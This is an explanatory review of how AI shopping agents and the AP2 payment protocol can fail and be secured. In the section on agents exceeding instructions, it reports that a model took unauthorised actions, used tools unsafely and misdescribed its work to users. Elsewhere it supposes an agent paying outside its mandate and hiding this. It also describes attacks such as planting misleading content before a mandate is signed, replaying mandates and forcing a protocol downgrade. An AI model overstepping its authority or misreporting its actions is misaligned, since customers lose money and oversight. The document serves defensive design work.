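The ratings come from AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. It averages two numbers, each between 0 and 10. One is the threat's score under CVSS, the standard measure of how severe a software flaw is. The other is the sum of scores for ten features of agents that could make the threat worse, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. AIVSS then multiplies the average by one factor for how far attackers have already used the threat and another for any defences in place. Aviv and colleagues set the attack factor to 0.97, because they had demonstrations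 but no known attacks on live systems, and the defence factor to 1, which assumes no defences.

Their worked case is the planting of misleading content before anyone signs, the type of attack that Debi and colleagues tested. It has a CVSS score of 8.3 and 6.5 points for agent features:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.178, which rounds to 7.2

High scores run from 7.0 to 8.9, so this threat barely qualifies. If one agent feature had scored half a point lower, the threat's score would have been 6.9, which is medium.

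Replaying a mandate has a higher CVSS score, 8.9, but depends less on features specific to agents. It gets 4 points for those features when one agent reuses a mandate and 5 when several agents use it at once, so its overall scores are 6.3 and 6.7, both medium. A high overall rating therefore partly reflects how much a threat depends on agents, and it doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much money customers would lose.

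One person assigned the original scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight independent raters from universities and industry to apply the same rules to a sample of 25 threats. Each rated 15, and 111 of the 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original score. Agreement was 0.98 out of 1 on a statistical measure that gives credit for near misses and 0.80 on a stricter one, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The scores are fairly reproducible, at least among people who receive the same threat descriptions and rules. The raters did not test whether the rules measure real danger.

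Aviv and colleagues built their own test bed because they could not find a complete public AP2 deployment and Google's public code covers only part of the protocol. Their attacks show that a failure is possible in a system with the same weaknesses, but not how many companies will build such systems or how many customers would approve an $80 ceiling for a $50 camera. The demonstrations also cover only AP2, so they do not show whether a bank's fraud system would have blocked the payment.

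### Valid mandates used twice or in the wrong place

A mandate can express exactly what the customer wanted and still lead to a wrong payment if it is reused or sent to a different shop. This can happen by accident. An agent that receives no reply may resend its order, or several copies of its software may submit the same order at once. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by four eBay employees, also considers attackers who copy mandates from debugging logs.

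They argued that AP2, as it then stood, did not require a verifier to remember which mandates it had already accepted, or to confirm when a payment arrived that the mandate was meant for that shop. Their solution is a checkpoint between the agent and the shop that adds two tests. The first uses a hash of the circumstances in which the mandate should apply:

*h* = SHA-256(*task*, *agent*, *merchant*, *scope*)

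The signed mandate contains a hash of the agent, shop and operation it authorises. When a request arrives, the checkpoint recomputes the hash from the actual agent, shop and operation, and rejects the request if the two hashes differ. The second test looks up the mandate's nonce in a shared register and records it in the same step, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both count as the first use.

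In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the checkpoint stopped all of them. The register was needed to catch repeated use at the same shop, and the hash was needed to catch mandates sent elsewhere. At 10,000 payments a second, the checks took about 3.8 milliseconds each, mostly to verify signatures.

The perfect score was nearly inevitable, because Lan and colleagues compared verifiers with and without two tests, using attacks that those tests were designed to catch. The timing result is more useful because it suggests that the tests add too little delay to justify leaving them out, although the simulation used a mock-up of the merchant's system. The checkpoint also rejects any mandate older than a set limit, and Lan and colleagues suggest 60 seconds. This limit suits a closed mandate signed moments before payment, but it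 would rule out an open mandate that must stay valid for weeks until a price falls.

AP2 version 0.2 addressed much of this with cart hashes, key binding and replay defences. Aviv and colleagues still list replay among their 48 threats, partly because one open mandate can support several purchases at the same time. They also demonstrated a forced return to version 0.1, which leaves a purchase without the new defences.

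*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* generalizes from the replay work that a shop should check each mandate for itself against the live request and the current state of the sale, including who is asking, for which action and under which rules, rather than treat the mandate as final permission.

None of this helps if the agent was misled before it obtained the mandate. Lan and colleagues describe manipulation of a legitimate agent as an open problem that their checkpoint cannot solve.

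### Mistakes with no attacker

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market that appeared a month after AP2's announcement, was an early attempt to study how agents shop. It set out to test whether sellers can manipulate agents, and whether agents favour an offer for its position in the search results or for arriving first. An agent with such a bias could pass over the best racket even if nobody attacked it, and the limits in a mandate would not reveal why.

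Later studies tested newer models on more detailed tasks. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models released by mid-2026 on 200 buying and selling tasks each. Ordinary code checked every action before it took effect, much as AP2's verifiers do. The models' average scores ranged from 65.9% to 85.6%.

In one task, the buyer wanted the highest-quality product that cost at most $140 and had at least a year's warranty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 correctly narrowed the catalogue to two products, but bought the $91 one with a quality score of 82 instead of the $108 one with a score of 96. The purchase was within the agent's authority and met the price and warranty limits, so the system accepted it and the payment settled.

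A mandate could not easily have prevented this. Code can compare $91 with $140 by looking at the cart, but checking "put quality first" requires comparing the purchase with products that are not in the cart. A verifier would need to know what else was on sale at that moment and how the customer measures quality. "Cheapest", "most suitable" and many other ordinary requests present the same difficulty.

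Of the 2,000 runs, 861 did not earn full marks. Fan and colleagues traced 314 of these mainly to missing or wrong evidence, 208 to omitted or incorrect actions, 159 to poor choices, and 122 to unsafe or rejected actions. The other 58 were tied between causes. In 99 of the 861, the final records were identical to those of a fully correct run, so a check of only the completed order and payment would have missed the error.

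*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests shopping agents on requests that leave some requirements unstated. Its 662 tasks use real Amazon products and divide each shopper's requirements among her opening request, a stored profile and answers that she gives only if the agent asks the right question. The agent must recommend one product, which counts as correct if it is the intended one or meets every requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of seven models, at 57.1%.

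Requirements that the shopper only implied were especially difficult. The models averaged 51.8% when her opening request contained at most one of them, and 27.2% when it contained three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect. Nearly all the models read the shopper's profile, but they often failed to apply it. A shopping agent that drafts a mandate must also turn a casual request into exact limits. Aviv and colleagues list as a threat an agent that fills in missing limits itself instead of asking.

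These scores do not predict how often real purchases go wrong. Each of Du's tasks has about ten requirements, and missing one can make the answer wrong, whereas a real shopper might be happy with a product that meets nine. Fan and colleagues used simulated trading partners that followed fixed rules, and chose tasks to cover many skills rather than to match what people buy. Newer models may also do better. Still, both studies found frequent errors when nobody was trying to deceive the agent, so defences against attackers would address only part of the problem.

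### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent may also understand a limit and act outside it. Partly for this reason, in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and she had the same concern about how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

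Making an agent more persistent can make this problem worse. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. In the same article, Jain said it is difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. For example, a shopper wants an agent to try a second shop when the first has sold out, but not to try a second card when the first is declined.

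These accounts rely largely on one Wall Street Journal report. They do not report how often the model exceeded its scope, and none describes a test involving shopping. They support the claim that a capable model can disregard limits, but they provide no basis for estimating how many purchases would be affected.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

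Mandates protect better against this behaviour than against misreading. If the agent decides that a $320 racket is worth the extra money, the credential provider will still refuse a payment above $300. But this works only if the agent has no way to pay outside the mandate. An agent that is also logged in to the customer's shop account could use the card stored there, and no verifier would check that order against her limits. If the agent also reports its actions inaccurately, she may not learn what it did until she sees a receipt from the shop or her bank.

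### Filtering what the agent reads

Debi and colleagues recommend screening outside text with prompt-injection detectors before it reaches the model. They name several but used none in their 30 runs, so their study does not show how well one would have worked against their attack.

A filter adds a step to every page the agent reads. If it is too strict, it may remove an honest merchant's instructions on choosing a size, and if it is too lenient, it lets hostile text through. Aviv and colleagues also describe manipulation that passes the filters, using persuasive language without any obvious command. Advertising has always contained such language, and a filter cannot remove it all without removing the product description.

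Some legitimate tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds in outside text. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, sorts a set of shopping requests by how much they leave open. In one, the user says that Alice has sent an urgent email and asks the agent to fulfil her request. Blocking all instructions in emails would make this task impossible, so a filter that allowed it would have to judge whether the user would want Alice's request fulfilled.

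Filtering is worth having against crude attacks, but it does nothing about an honest misreading or an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### Checking rules outside the model

AP2 separates the model from the code that checks it, and a stronger defence is to extend that separation to the drafting of the mandate. For the camera purchase, Aviv and colleagues recommend that text from the shop should never be accepted as a reason to raise a spending limit or remove a restriction, however convincing it is. Fixed rules outside the model would send any such change back to the customer, and the company would keep a record of every change to a sub-agent's instructions.

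*Provable Authority*, a proposal from the identity company ChainIT, takes this separation further. The agent can gather information and suggest a payment, but its credential for this work can never be used to pay. Once the rules and any necessary approvals permit the exact transaction, a separate system issues a single-use credential. The proposed architecture is based on ChainIT's own products.

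In Fan and colleagues' simulated market, such rules caught one problem and missed another. In one run, a merchant's agent included the buyer's private budget in a message, and a privacy rule stopped the message before it took effect. In another, a buyer's agent chose a cheaper, well-reviewed product over the one that met a required safety check. The system allowed the sale because the agent had authority to buy the product, and the mistake was identified only in later scoring.

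Checking a purchase against the rules takes little computing time, judging by the few milliseconds in Lan and colleagues' simulation. The bigger problems are that people must write and update rules for many kinds of purchase, and that badly written rules will block honest orders. The rules also need a reliable source for what the customer wanted. A program can reject an $80 ceiling only if it has a record of her $50 limit. If that figure comes from the agent, a misled agent can supply the wrong one, so the customer would have to enter the most important limits herself, on a screen the agent does not control.

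### Tightening the limits

Narrower limits reduce the damage from all three causes, because they leave less for the agent to decide. How much a customer can narrow them depends on what she is buying. One request in *AutoDojo* is for two more of a T-shirt the user bought last month, and a mandate could limit that purchase to a single product number and a quantity. Another is "Please buy a smart watch for me", which leaves the brand, price and features open.

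To tighten the second request, the user would have to do much of the shopping she wanted to delegate. In the quality-first task, a minimum quality score of 90 would have ruled out the cheaper product. But to choose that number, she would have needed to know how the products on sale were rated, and the same minimum might exclude every product next month. Du and colleagues' results suggest that many requirements will never be included in the mandate, because shoppers don't state them and agents often fail to infer them.

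Tight limits also cause orders to fail. An agent that may buy only one model of racket from one shop cannot complete the order if the shop has sold out. For groceries or repeat orders, the customer can name the exact product, and a failed order does little harm. A lower spending ceiling is easier to set for almost any purchase, and it caps the cost of a bad choice, though it does not improve the agent's choice.

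### Asking the person again

The customer knows best what she wanted, so the most direct defence is to show her the purchase before it goes ahead. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can work on a large scale, arguing that a system that messages people for each approval cannot keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take.

Asking more questions does not guarantee a better result either. In Du and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 questioned the shopper in every task, usually near the start, and met 70.9% of the requirements that only a question could reveal. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions in at most a fifth of tasks and met 68.6% of them, presumably because a product that suits a shopper's stated needs often suits some of her unstated ones. An agent that asks early may not yet have found which details distinguish the available products. Once it has found two suitable rackets,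 it can ask the shopper which grip size she needs. That is easier to answer usefully than a general question about her preferences.

The content of an approval request matters as much as its timing. In the camera demonstration, the customer received a request but it failed to protect her. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and state plainly when a mandate does not restrict who can receive the money. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* notes that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol specifies what evidence a person needs before approving a delegated action, or which changes she should hear about. A useful request for the $120 racket would include a picture and the words "child's size", which a list of product numbers and prices would omit.

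ChainIT's proposal would limit the interruptions. The agent could act alone within the limits, but a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible payment method would require a person to approve the exact transaction with a biometric check. This should catch many cases of an agent exceeding its authority, provided that code outside the model triggers the request. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra are a reason not to leave that decision to the agent. But buying the child's racket breaks none of these limits, so it would not trigger a request. To catch that mistake, the customer would have to review the final cart even when the purchase satisfies every rule, which makes more sense for an expensive, nonreturnable racket than for a can of tennis balls.

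## 2026: passing authority from one agent to another

The tennis player's shopping agent could ask one agent to choose a racket and another to find shoes, and each might belong to a different company. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework proposed at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect agents to hand tasks to each other far more often in future.

If the helpers only give advice, the first agent can sign the purchase under its own mandate. But a helper that has to pay needs its own authority. Under version 0.2 of AP2, mandates could in principle pass from one shopping agent to another, but the specification leaves this out of scope. An open mandate is tied to the first agent's key, so a helper cannot use it without that key. If the first agent shared its private key, the shop could not tell the two agents apart, and the helper could use every other mandate tied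 to that key.

### What the last verifier must establish

Suppose that the player's agent passes the racket purchase to a specialist, which passes the order to a buying agent. The shop deals only with the buying agent. Before anyone accepts the order, the verifiers need to establish four things:

1. The player, who is entitled to use the account, made the original grant.
2. Each agent in the chain received its authority from the one before it.
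3. No agent passed on more authority than it had.
4. Nobody has withdrawn a grant on which the buying agent depends.

A token saying that the buying agent may spend $200 does not by itself establish any of these. The specialist may have had only $150 to pass on, or the player may have cancelled the errand an hour ago. The shop can rely on the token only if it trusts that the issuer checked the rest. OAuth's token exchange can add a list of earlier agents, but under the standard, shops are not to base access decisions on that list. Ordinary activity logs have a similar gap. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in their architecture proposal, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, that a log may contain every call without showing which grant each call was made under.

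One solution is for each agent to sign the authority it passes on, which lengthens the kind of chain that Verifiable Intent uses. Call the player's signed grant *g*₀ and its limits *L*₀. The agent that holds grant *g*ᵢ₋₁ writes the next one, *g*ᵢ, which contains the next agent's public key, the new limits *L*ᵢ and a hash of *g*ᵢ₋₁. It signs *g*ᵢ with its own private key. The verifier checks the player's signature on *g*₀, then checks each later signature with the public key in the grant before it. It also tests whether:

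*L*ᵢ ⊆ *L*ᵢ₋₁

This means the previous grant also allowed every purchase the new one allows. If a specialist that may spend $200 writes a grant for $250, the test fails. The hash ties each grant to its own chain.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes several designs of this kind. One, AIP, uses signed credentials to tie authority to specific requests. Another, CAPMAS, chooses permissions based on the meaning of the task, then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening them. Zhou and Zhang note that choosing permissions may depend on a language model. If the model chooses badly, the cryptography will preserve its mistake. By contrast, they say emerging industry standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, cover authentication but only broad permissions.

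### Two helpers with $200 each

Narrowing each grant does not protect a shared budget. Suppose the player allows $300 for a racket and a pair of shoes. Her agent doesn't know how much each item will cost, so it gives each of two helpers a limit of $200. Both grants are narrower than the original, and every signature is valid, but together the helpers can spend $400. One shop might accept a $199 racket order and another a $180 shoe order, and neither would see that the $379 total exceeds the $300 budget.

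The agent could give each helper $150 instead. That would keep the total within $300 without any coordination, but it would rule out the $199 racket even if the shoes cost only $80.

A shared balance is more flexible. Before each purchase, a helper asks a ledger to reserve the money. If the budget is *B*, the helpers have already spent *S*, and the ledger is holding *H* for purchases in progress, it accepts a request for amount *a* only if:

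*S* + *H* + *a* ≤ *B*

The ledger must test the amount and reserve it in one step. Otherwise, two requests could both read the same balance before either reduced it. The two helpers' requests might go as follows:

| Request | Result | Amount still available |
|---|---|---|
| Racket helper asks for $199 | Reserved | $101 |
| Shoe helper asks for $180 | Refused | $101 |
| Shoe helper asks for $95 | Reserved | $6 |

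*Provable Authority*, the proposal from ChainIT, includes such a ledger. A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact purchase, and the system hashes its details, including the payer, payee, amount and expiry time.
2. Ordinary code compares the purchase with the agent's grant and checks that the grant is still in force.
3. The ledger reserves the amount.
4. The system issues a single-use payment credential tied to the hash and the reservation.
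5. The payment gateway recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction, uses up the credential and submits the payment.

In ChainIT's example, an agent with $5,000 left to spend that month makes two $4,000 proposals at the same time. One reservation succeeds and the other fails. The agent is not allowed to pass on its authority, so ChainIT does not work through the case of two helpers. The ledger could handle them in the same way, as long as both must pay through it.

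Lost replies are also a problem. Suppose the racket helper submits its payment and gets no reply. If the ledger releases the $199, the helpers may spend it again after the first payment went through. But if the ledger holds the money indefinitely, the player may never get her shoes. ChainIT's design treats the result as unknown and requires the gateway to look up the payment before trying again. Zhou and Zhang describe this as an open problem, because some outside services cannot report whether a request completed. A refund may correct an extra purchase once somebody notices it.

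ChainIT reports no tests of its design. Zhou and Zhang also describe Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks budgets and past actions. Its result for combinations of agents assumes the system decides on actions one at a time, so the result does not cover two payment servers that approve purchases at the same time without a shared record.

### Withdrawing one grant among several

A helper can also receive authority by more than one route. Suppose the player has a sports agent and a household agent, and both authorise the same specialist to buy tennis balls from her account. The specialist authorises a delivery agent at another company to pay for shipping. The sports agent then withdraws its grant.

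If the system cancels the specialist and everyone below it, the household agent's orders stop as well, although nobody withdrew that grant. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error can happen if the sports agent was the specialist's only source of authority. The sports agent's company may cancel the specialist but miss the delivery agent, which is in another company's records. The delivery agent could then keep paying for shipping without anyone's permission.

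Liu and colleagues treat each grant as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the player. If *G* is the network of grants for a particular permission, reach(*G*) is the set of agents at the end of such a path. Withdrawing grant *e* should remove exactly these agents:

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

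The backslash means "except", so the agents to remove are those that had authority before the withdrawal and have no route to it afterwards. In the tennis-ball example, the set is empty because the specialist and the delivery agent can still trace their authority through the household agent.

That result would be dangerous if an attacker had taken over the specialist. The player would need to withdraw both grants, and the system would have to calculate their combined effect. Withdrawing either grant alone cuts off no agents, so calculating each withdrawal separately and adding the results would leave the hijacked specialist active. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches they sampled in randomly generated networks.

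They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, a toolkit for building systems of agents, and compared methods on 1,960 withdrawals. Cancelling every agent below the withdrawn grant was right 35.7% of the time. Cancelling only within one company was right 49.0% of the time, and missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary. VERA's own method necessarily scored 100%, because its formula defined the right answer.

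Agents had several sources of authority in 13 of the 25 combinations, but the researchers had designed those workflows themselves. They also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Of the 47 workflow diagrams they extracted, 31 contained a step that could follow from more than one earlier step. This suggests that such steps are common in agent software, although the diagrams do not show who authorised payments.

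A shop can use VERA without keeping a map of every grant. Instead, it can receive a proof that gives a surviving path for each agent that keeps its authority and, for each agent that loses it, a complete list of the grants that agent had accepted, signed by the agent's own company. Without this list, a dishonest sender could leave out a valid grant and make a working agent appear cut off. The Python prototype rejected all 260 attempts at such omissions in the LangGraph tests. In a network of 2,000 agents, checking a proof took a median of 464 milliseconds. The shop would check the proof when it received an update and save the result, so the delay would not apply to every purchase.

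VERA does not send withdrawal notices to shops, so its answer is correct only for the withdrawals that the shop has received. Liu and colleagues estimate the exposure by multiplying the rate of activity by how long the old permission remains usable. If a helper makes two purchases an hour, shops save its status for six hours, and an update takes another hour to arrive, the helper could make 2 × (6 + 1) = 14 purchases after losing its authority. VERA also does not solve the problem of a company signing conflicting records. The formula applies only when any one grant is enough, not when two people must both approve a purchase and losing either approval should stop it.

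### Instructions that change along the way

A request can lose important details as agents pass it on, even when they all obey the signed limits. Suppose the player asks for an adult racket costing at most $200. Her agent asks the specialist for "a good racket under $200", and the specialist tells the buying agent to find the cheapest one in that range. The buying agent can now choose the $120 child's racket without violating its instructions or any agent's spending limit.

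*Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an individual internet draft, identifies several ways this can happen. Agents may reinterpret an ambiguous request a little at each step. Software may also cut out the original wording. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, normally gives each agent in a sequence the previous agent's full conversation, but developers can choose to pass on only that agent's reply. A dishonest agent can alter the instructions. Encrypting the connections does not prevent this, because the agent has to decrypt the message to act on it.

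Tomašev and colleagues connect the problem to the "zone of indifference", a term from management research for the range of orders people follow without question. An AI agent may follow any instruction that does not break an explicit safety rule, so small misunderstandings can spread down a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person. This would help only if the agent recognised the ambiguity, and "find the cheapest racket under $200" does not look ambiguous to an agent that never saw the word "adult".

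Jiang and colleagues propose sending the original limits along with the rewritten instructions. Each agent that rewrites an instruction would compare the result with those limits, and could narrow its authority but not widen it. The final verifier would have to check the actual order against the same limits itself, because a dishonest agent earlier in the chain cannot be trusted to report its own changes. This would catch the child's racket if the original limits included "adult" in a form that software could test.

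Investigators need to look for missing checks as well as broken limits. An agent that spends $250 under a $200 limit leaves a visible violation in the record, but an agent that skips a required approval may leave nothing. Investigators can find that failure only if they know which approvals were required.

### Matching authority to the task and the helper

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the authority an agent passes on for a task should depend on how much harm a failure would cause, whether it is reversible, how easy the result is to check, and how subjective success is. For example, a helper agent could have standing permission to buy tennis balls but would need new, one-time permission to buy an expensive racket.

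Authority should also depend on the helper. An agent with little record of good work might have a low spending cap and closer supervision. The framework treats permission to delegate separately. The specialist may know a lot about rackets but be a poor judge of other agents. Before passing on its authority, the specialist might need approval from an outside verifier that has checked the new helper and the permissions it would receive.

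The framework also recommends dividing a task until someone can check each part. For example, "list the adult rackets in stock for under $200" is easier to verify than "find a good racket." The final choice still depends on the player's taste, so she may have to choose from the list herself. Choosing helpers, agreeing on terms and checking their work also takes time and money, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should skip this process for short, simple tasks and act directly.

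This is sensible guidance, but the paper proposes a framework, not a working payment system. A company would still have to decide what counts as an expensive purchase or an experienced helper, and how much each helper may spend.

### How much of the chain to reveal

A complete record would let a shop check every transfer, but companies have reasons to keep parts of it private. A racket specialist may not want the player's agent to know its supplier, since the agent could go directly to the supplier next time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the specialist check its supplier's work and send a signed report up the chain. The player's agent would then rely on the specialist's checks, which an independent organisation could certify. However, they also want the specialist to submit the full chain of signed statements when it finishes, which would make the supplier hard to hide.

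VERA's proofs have a similar problem. In tests on generated networks, they were 65% to 69% as large as the complete signed record, so a shop would still learn a lot about who works with whom. Liu and colleagues measured this disclosure but did not solve the privacy problem. A full chain of suppliers would also weaken the privacy that AP2's mandates get from selective disclosure.

Cryptography can hide some of the data. A helper could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran an agreed calculation correctly without revealing the information it used. These proofs require extra computation and may delay a purchase. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents competing on price and speed would skip expensive checks, and that customers with less money would receive weaker protection. They propose mandatory minimum checks for financial transactions.

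Competing companies would also have to share information. The $300 budget works only if the racket helper and the shoe helper use the same ledger, even when rival companies run them. The ledger's operator would see what each helper was spending, and an outage could stop both from buying. Investigating a bad purchase could require records from every company in the chain. Jiang and colleagues recommend a common format for those records, which would make them easier to combine but would not give companies a reason to share them.

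For most purchases, the simplest arrangement is to let the helpers search and have the first agent pay. The verifiers then need to check only that agent's mandate, and its single budget covers both the racket and the shoes. The first agent still has to check what the helpers recommend, and a helper that finds a bargain has to wait for the first agent to buy it.

When a helper needs to pay, a short chain of delegation is easier to check than a long one. The first agent could give the helper a small spending limit and forbid it to pass the authority on. For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything its helpers do or stop and ask the principal for new authority. If the racket specialist accepted that responsibility, the player's agent would have less need to know about the specialist's supplier,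 but the player would have to trust the specialist to control its helpers and pay for their mistakes.

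## 2026: checking that it is still the same agent

A mandate identifies the shopping agent by its public key, which can stay the same while almost everything else about the agent changes. The company behind the tennis player's agent could replace its language model, clear its memory, rewrite its instructions, add tools, move it to another server or sell the service.

### Key, lineage and behaviour

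"The same agent" can mean one that signs with the same private key, one with an unbroken, authorised history (its lineage), or one that behaves as it did before. An agent can have any one of these kinds of continuity without the other two.

Suppose an intruder breaks into the company's server, wipes the agent's memory and connects the signing key to a cheap model that buys whatever is listed first. The key is the same, but nobody authorised the change and the agent shops differently.

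If the company moves the agent to a new server with the player's approval, gives it a new key and installs a model that compares more shops and spends less, only the agent's lineage continues.

Finally, a former employee might copy the agent's memory and instructions and run them with the same model on his own computer, under his own key. The copy would probably choose the same racket, but it would have no authority to act for her.

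Checking a key takes a single signature test, like the one shops already run on signed web requests. Lineage and behaviour are harder to check, and researchers proposed several methods in 2026.

### Moving an agent without losing its lineage

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose a boundary between what an agent must keep and what its operator may replace. They write the lasting part as:

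*P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*)

*I* is the agent's identity, a stored description of what it is, its relationships and its values. *M* is its private memory, including unfinished work. *B* is its "body", meaning its versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The operator may replace the language model, the host computer, the chat channels and the harness, which is the software that feeds the model its input and runs its tools.

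These parts need not stay frozen. Memory grows, and the operator can revise the body or identity if someone with the right authority approves and the record shows it. Six rules, which the paper calls invariants, apply to a move:

| Rule | What must hold after the move | A violation by the player's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | The same identity version, with a traceable history | Someone edits the file that names the person it serves |
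| Memory | Earlier memory and unfinished work carry over | The record of a racket order disappears, so the agent orders again |
| Body | The same code, prompts and tools, unless someone separately approves a change | The move brings in a looser spending policy |
| Authority | Only one cooperating copy may act | The old and new servers both buy a racket |
| Capability | Gains and losses of ability are visible | The new server cannot reach her bank, and the agent quietly uses another payment service |
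| Self-description | Labels for the model, server or chat account do not replace the stored identity | The agent gives its model's name when she asks who it is |

To move the agent from one server to another, the operator would follow six steps:

1. Stop accepting new errands, finish or cancel those in progress, and raise a counter called the authority epoch. Software that follows the protocol then rejects anything the old server sends under the earlier number.
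2. Save a checkpoint with the versions of the identity, memory and body, plus any pending work.
3. Check the saved files' hashes, format and history, and confirm that the new server has the abilities the agent needs.
4. Connect the new server's model, chat channels and credentials.
5. Load the saved state into fresh sessions without yet accepting work.
6. Run the continuity checks, take the next epoch number, find out what happened to any action whose result is unclear, and resume.

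Zhao and Zhao built this design into an open-source agent body called Enoch. They moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, then moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. The recorded hashes of its identity and memory, its body version and 22 old task numbers survived these changes. In a separate test, an agent sorted four records on a laptop and added them up on a desktop, after which the laptop's copy would not restart.

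They also ran five supervised round trips between Codex and an outside system called Muse, along with five matching tasks that did not move between systems. All ten succeeded on the first attempt. In one more run, they killed the program waiting for Muse's reply. The task resumed from its checkpoint, finished once and rejected an answer addressed to the killed program.

The tasks were simple arithmetic, and a person relayed messages to Muse by hand. Nobody bought anything, and no test crashed the agent during an outside action such as a payment. Enoch also relies on the operator to confirm that no other copy is active, because two computers do not share a lock. If the former employee has a copy with working credentials, he can ignore the epoch counter. Zhao and Zhao say that to stop him, the outside services would have to reject his copy, or someone would have to revoke its credentials.

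### Judging whether a change was authorised

Enoch's rules apply mainly to moves, but an agent's state also changes while it works. It may forget an old conversation, correct a mistaken belief or learn that the player uses a different grip size. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to judge each of these changes.

The test records seven parts of an agent's state: a log of events, the memory drawn from it, acquired knowledge, beliefs with their reasons and revisions, relationships with people, governing rules, and the agent's description of itself. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, are not part of this state.

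To make a change, someone submits a proposal containing a hash of the old state, a list of changes, the signatures that authorise them and references to supporting evidence. A storage service adds a signed receipt linking the old state, the new state and the completed proposal. He and Yu call the whole bundle a witness. The verifier first retrieves the policy that applied at the time. It also repeats the listed changes, Δ, on the old state to confirm that they produce the new one:

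*X*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*X*ₜ, Δ)

It then runs eight checks:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Does the change start from the recorded previous state, and does the receipt match? |
| Authority | Did someone with permission for this kind of change sign it? |
| Provenance | Are the required sources available and unaltered? |
| History | Do earlier events survive in order, apart from authorised deletions? |
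| Time | Does each item's claimed date agree with when the agent acquired it? |
| Beliefs | Does evidence support every new or altered belief? |
| Relationships | Do interaction records support any change in how the agent treats someone? |
| Norms | Do the rules that nobody may amend remain? |

Each check can pass, fail or return "unknown". Any failure makes the change INVALID. If nothing fails but required evidence is missing, the result is INDETERMINATE. The change is VALID only if it passes every check.

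Suppose the player's agent proposes adding the belief that she will pay $400 for a good racket. If the proposal cites no evidence, the belief check returns "unknown" and the change waits. If it cites a message in which she set a limit of $300, the check fails. But a genuine record can contain a false claim. If the policy accepted shops' messages as evidence of what customers want, a dishonest shop could supply a properly recorded message saying that she would pay $400.

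He and Yu prove that examining the new state alone cannot settle whether an agent is a legitimate successor. Suppose the agent's company and the former employee each submit a request to continue as the player's agent, with exactly the same memory, beliefs and rules, but only the company has the authority to do so. Any test that examines only the contents must treat the two requests alike, so telling them apart requires evidence about authority.

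A genuine lineage is not enough either. An employee with permission to amend the agent's rules might sign the deletion of a rule that nobody may remove, such as "never spend above the customer's limit". The norms check would reject this change even though the signatures and receipt were authentic.

He and Yu tested their verifier on artificial records of 24 kinds of change, including fabricated memories, unauthorised successors and missing evidence. The verifier gave the expected answer in all 576 main test cases. A simple comparison of the old and new text accepted 60% of the 240 invalid changes and rejected 51 of the 240 legitimate ones. Checking lineage alone accepted 80% of the invalid changes.

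The perfect score means the code follows its specification, because the expected answers came from the same specification. The two weaker methods lacked information that the full verifier had, so the comparison does not show that the full verifier would outperform a well-designed commercial system. He and Yu ran no language models in these tests. Checks took about 6 milliseconds for a small change and about 421 milliseconds when the history, beliefs and relationships each held 1,024 records.

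The former employee could also copy both the state and its complete, authorised history. The verifier would then receive the same records that the real agent has and find them valid. To catch him, a live service would have to track which state is current and let only one authenticated copy act. The paper by He and Yu describes such a service, but they did not build one.

### Measuring drift after a model change

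With either method, an authorised model upgrade leaves the lineage intact even if the agent starts buying different things. Detecting that change requires testing the agent's behaviour.

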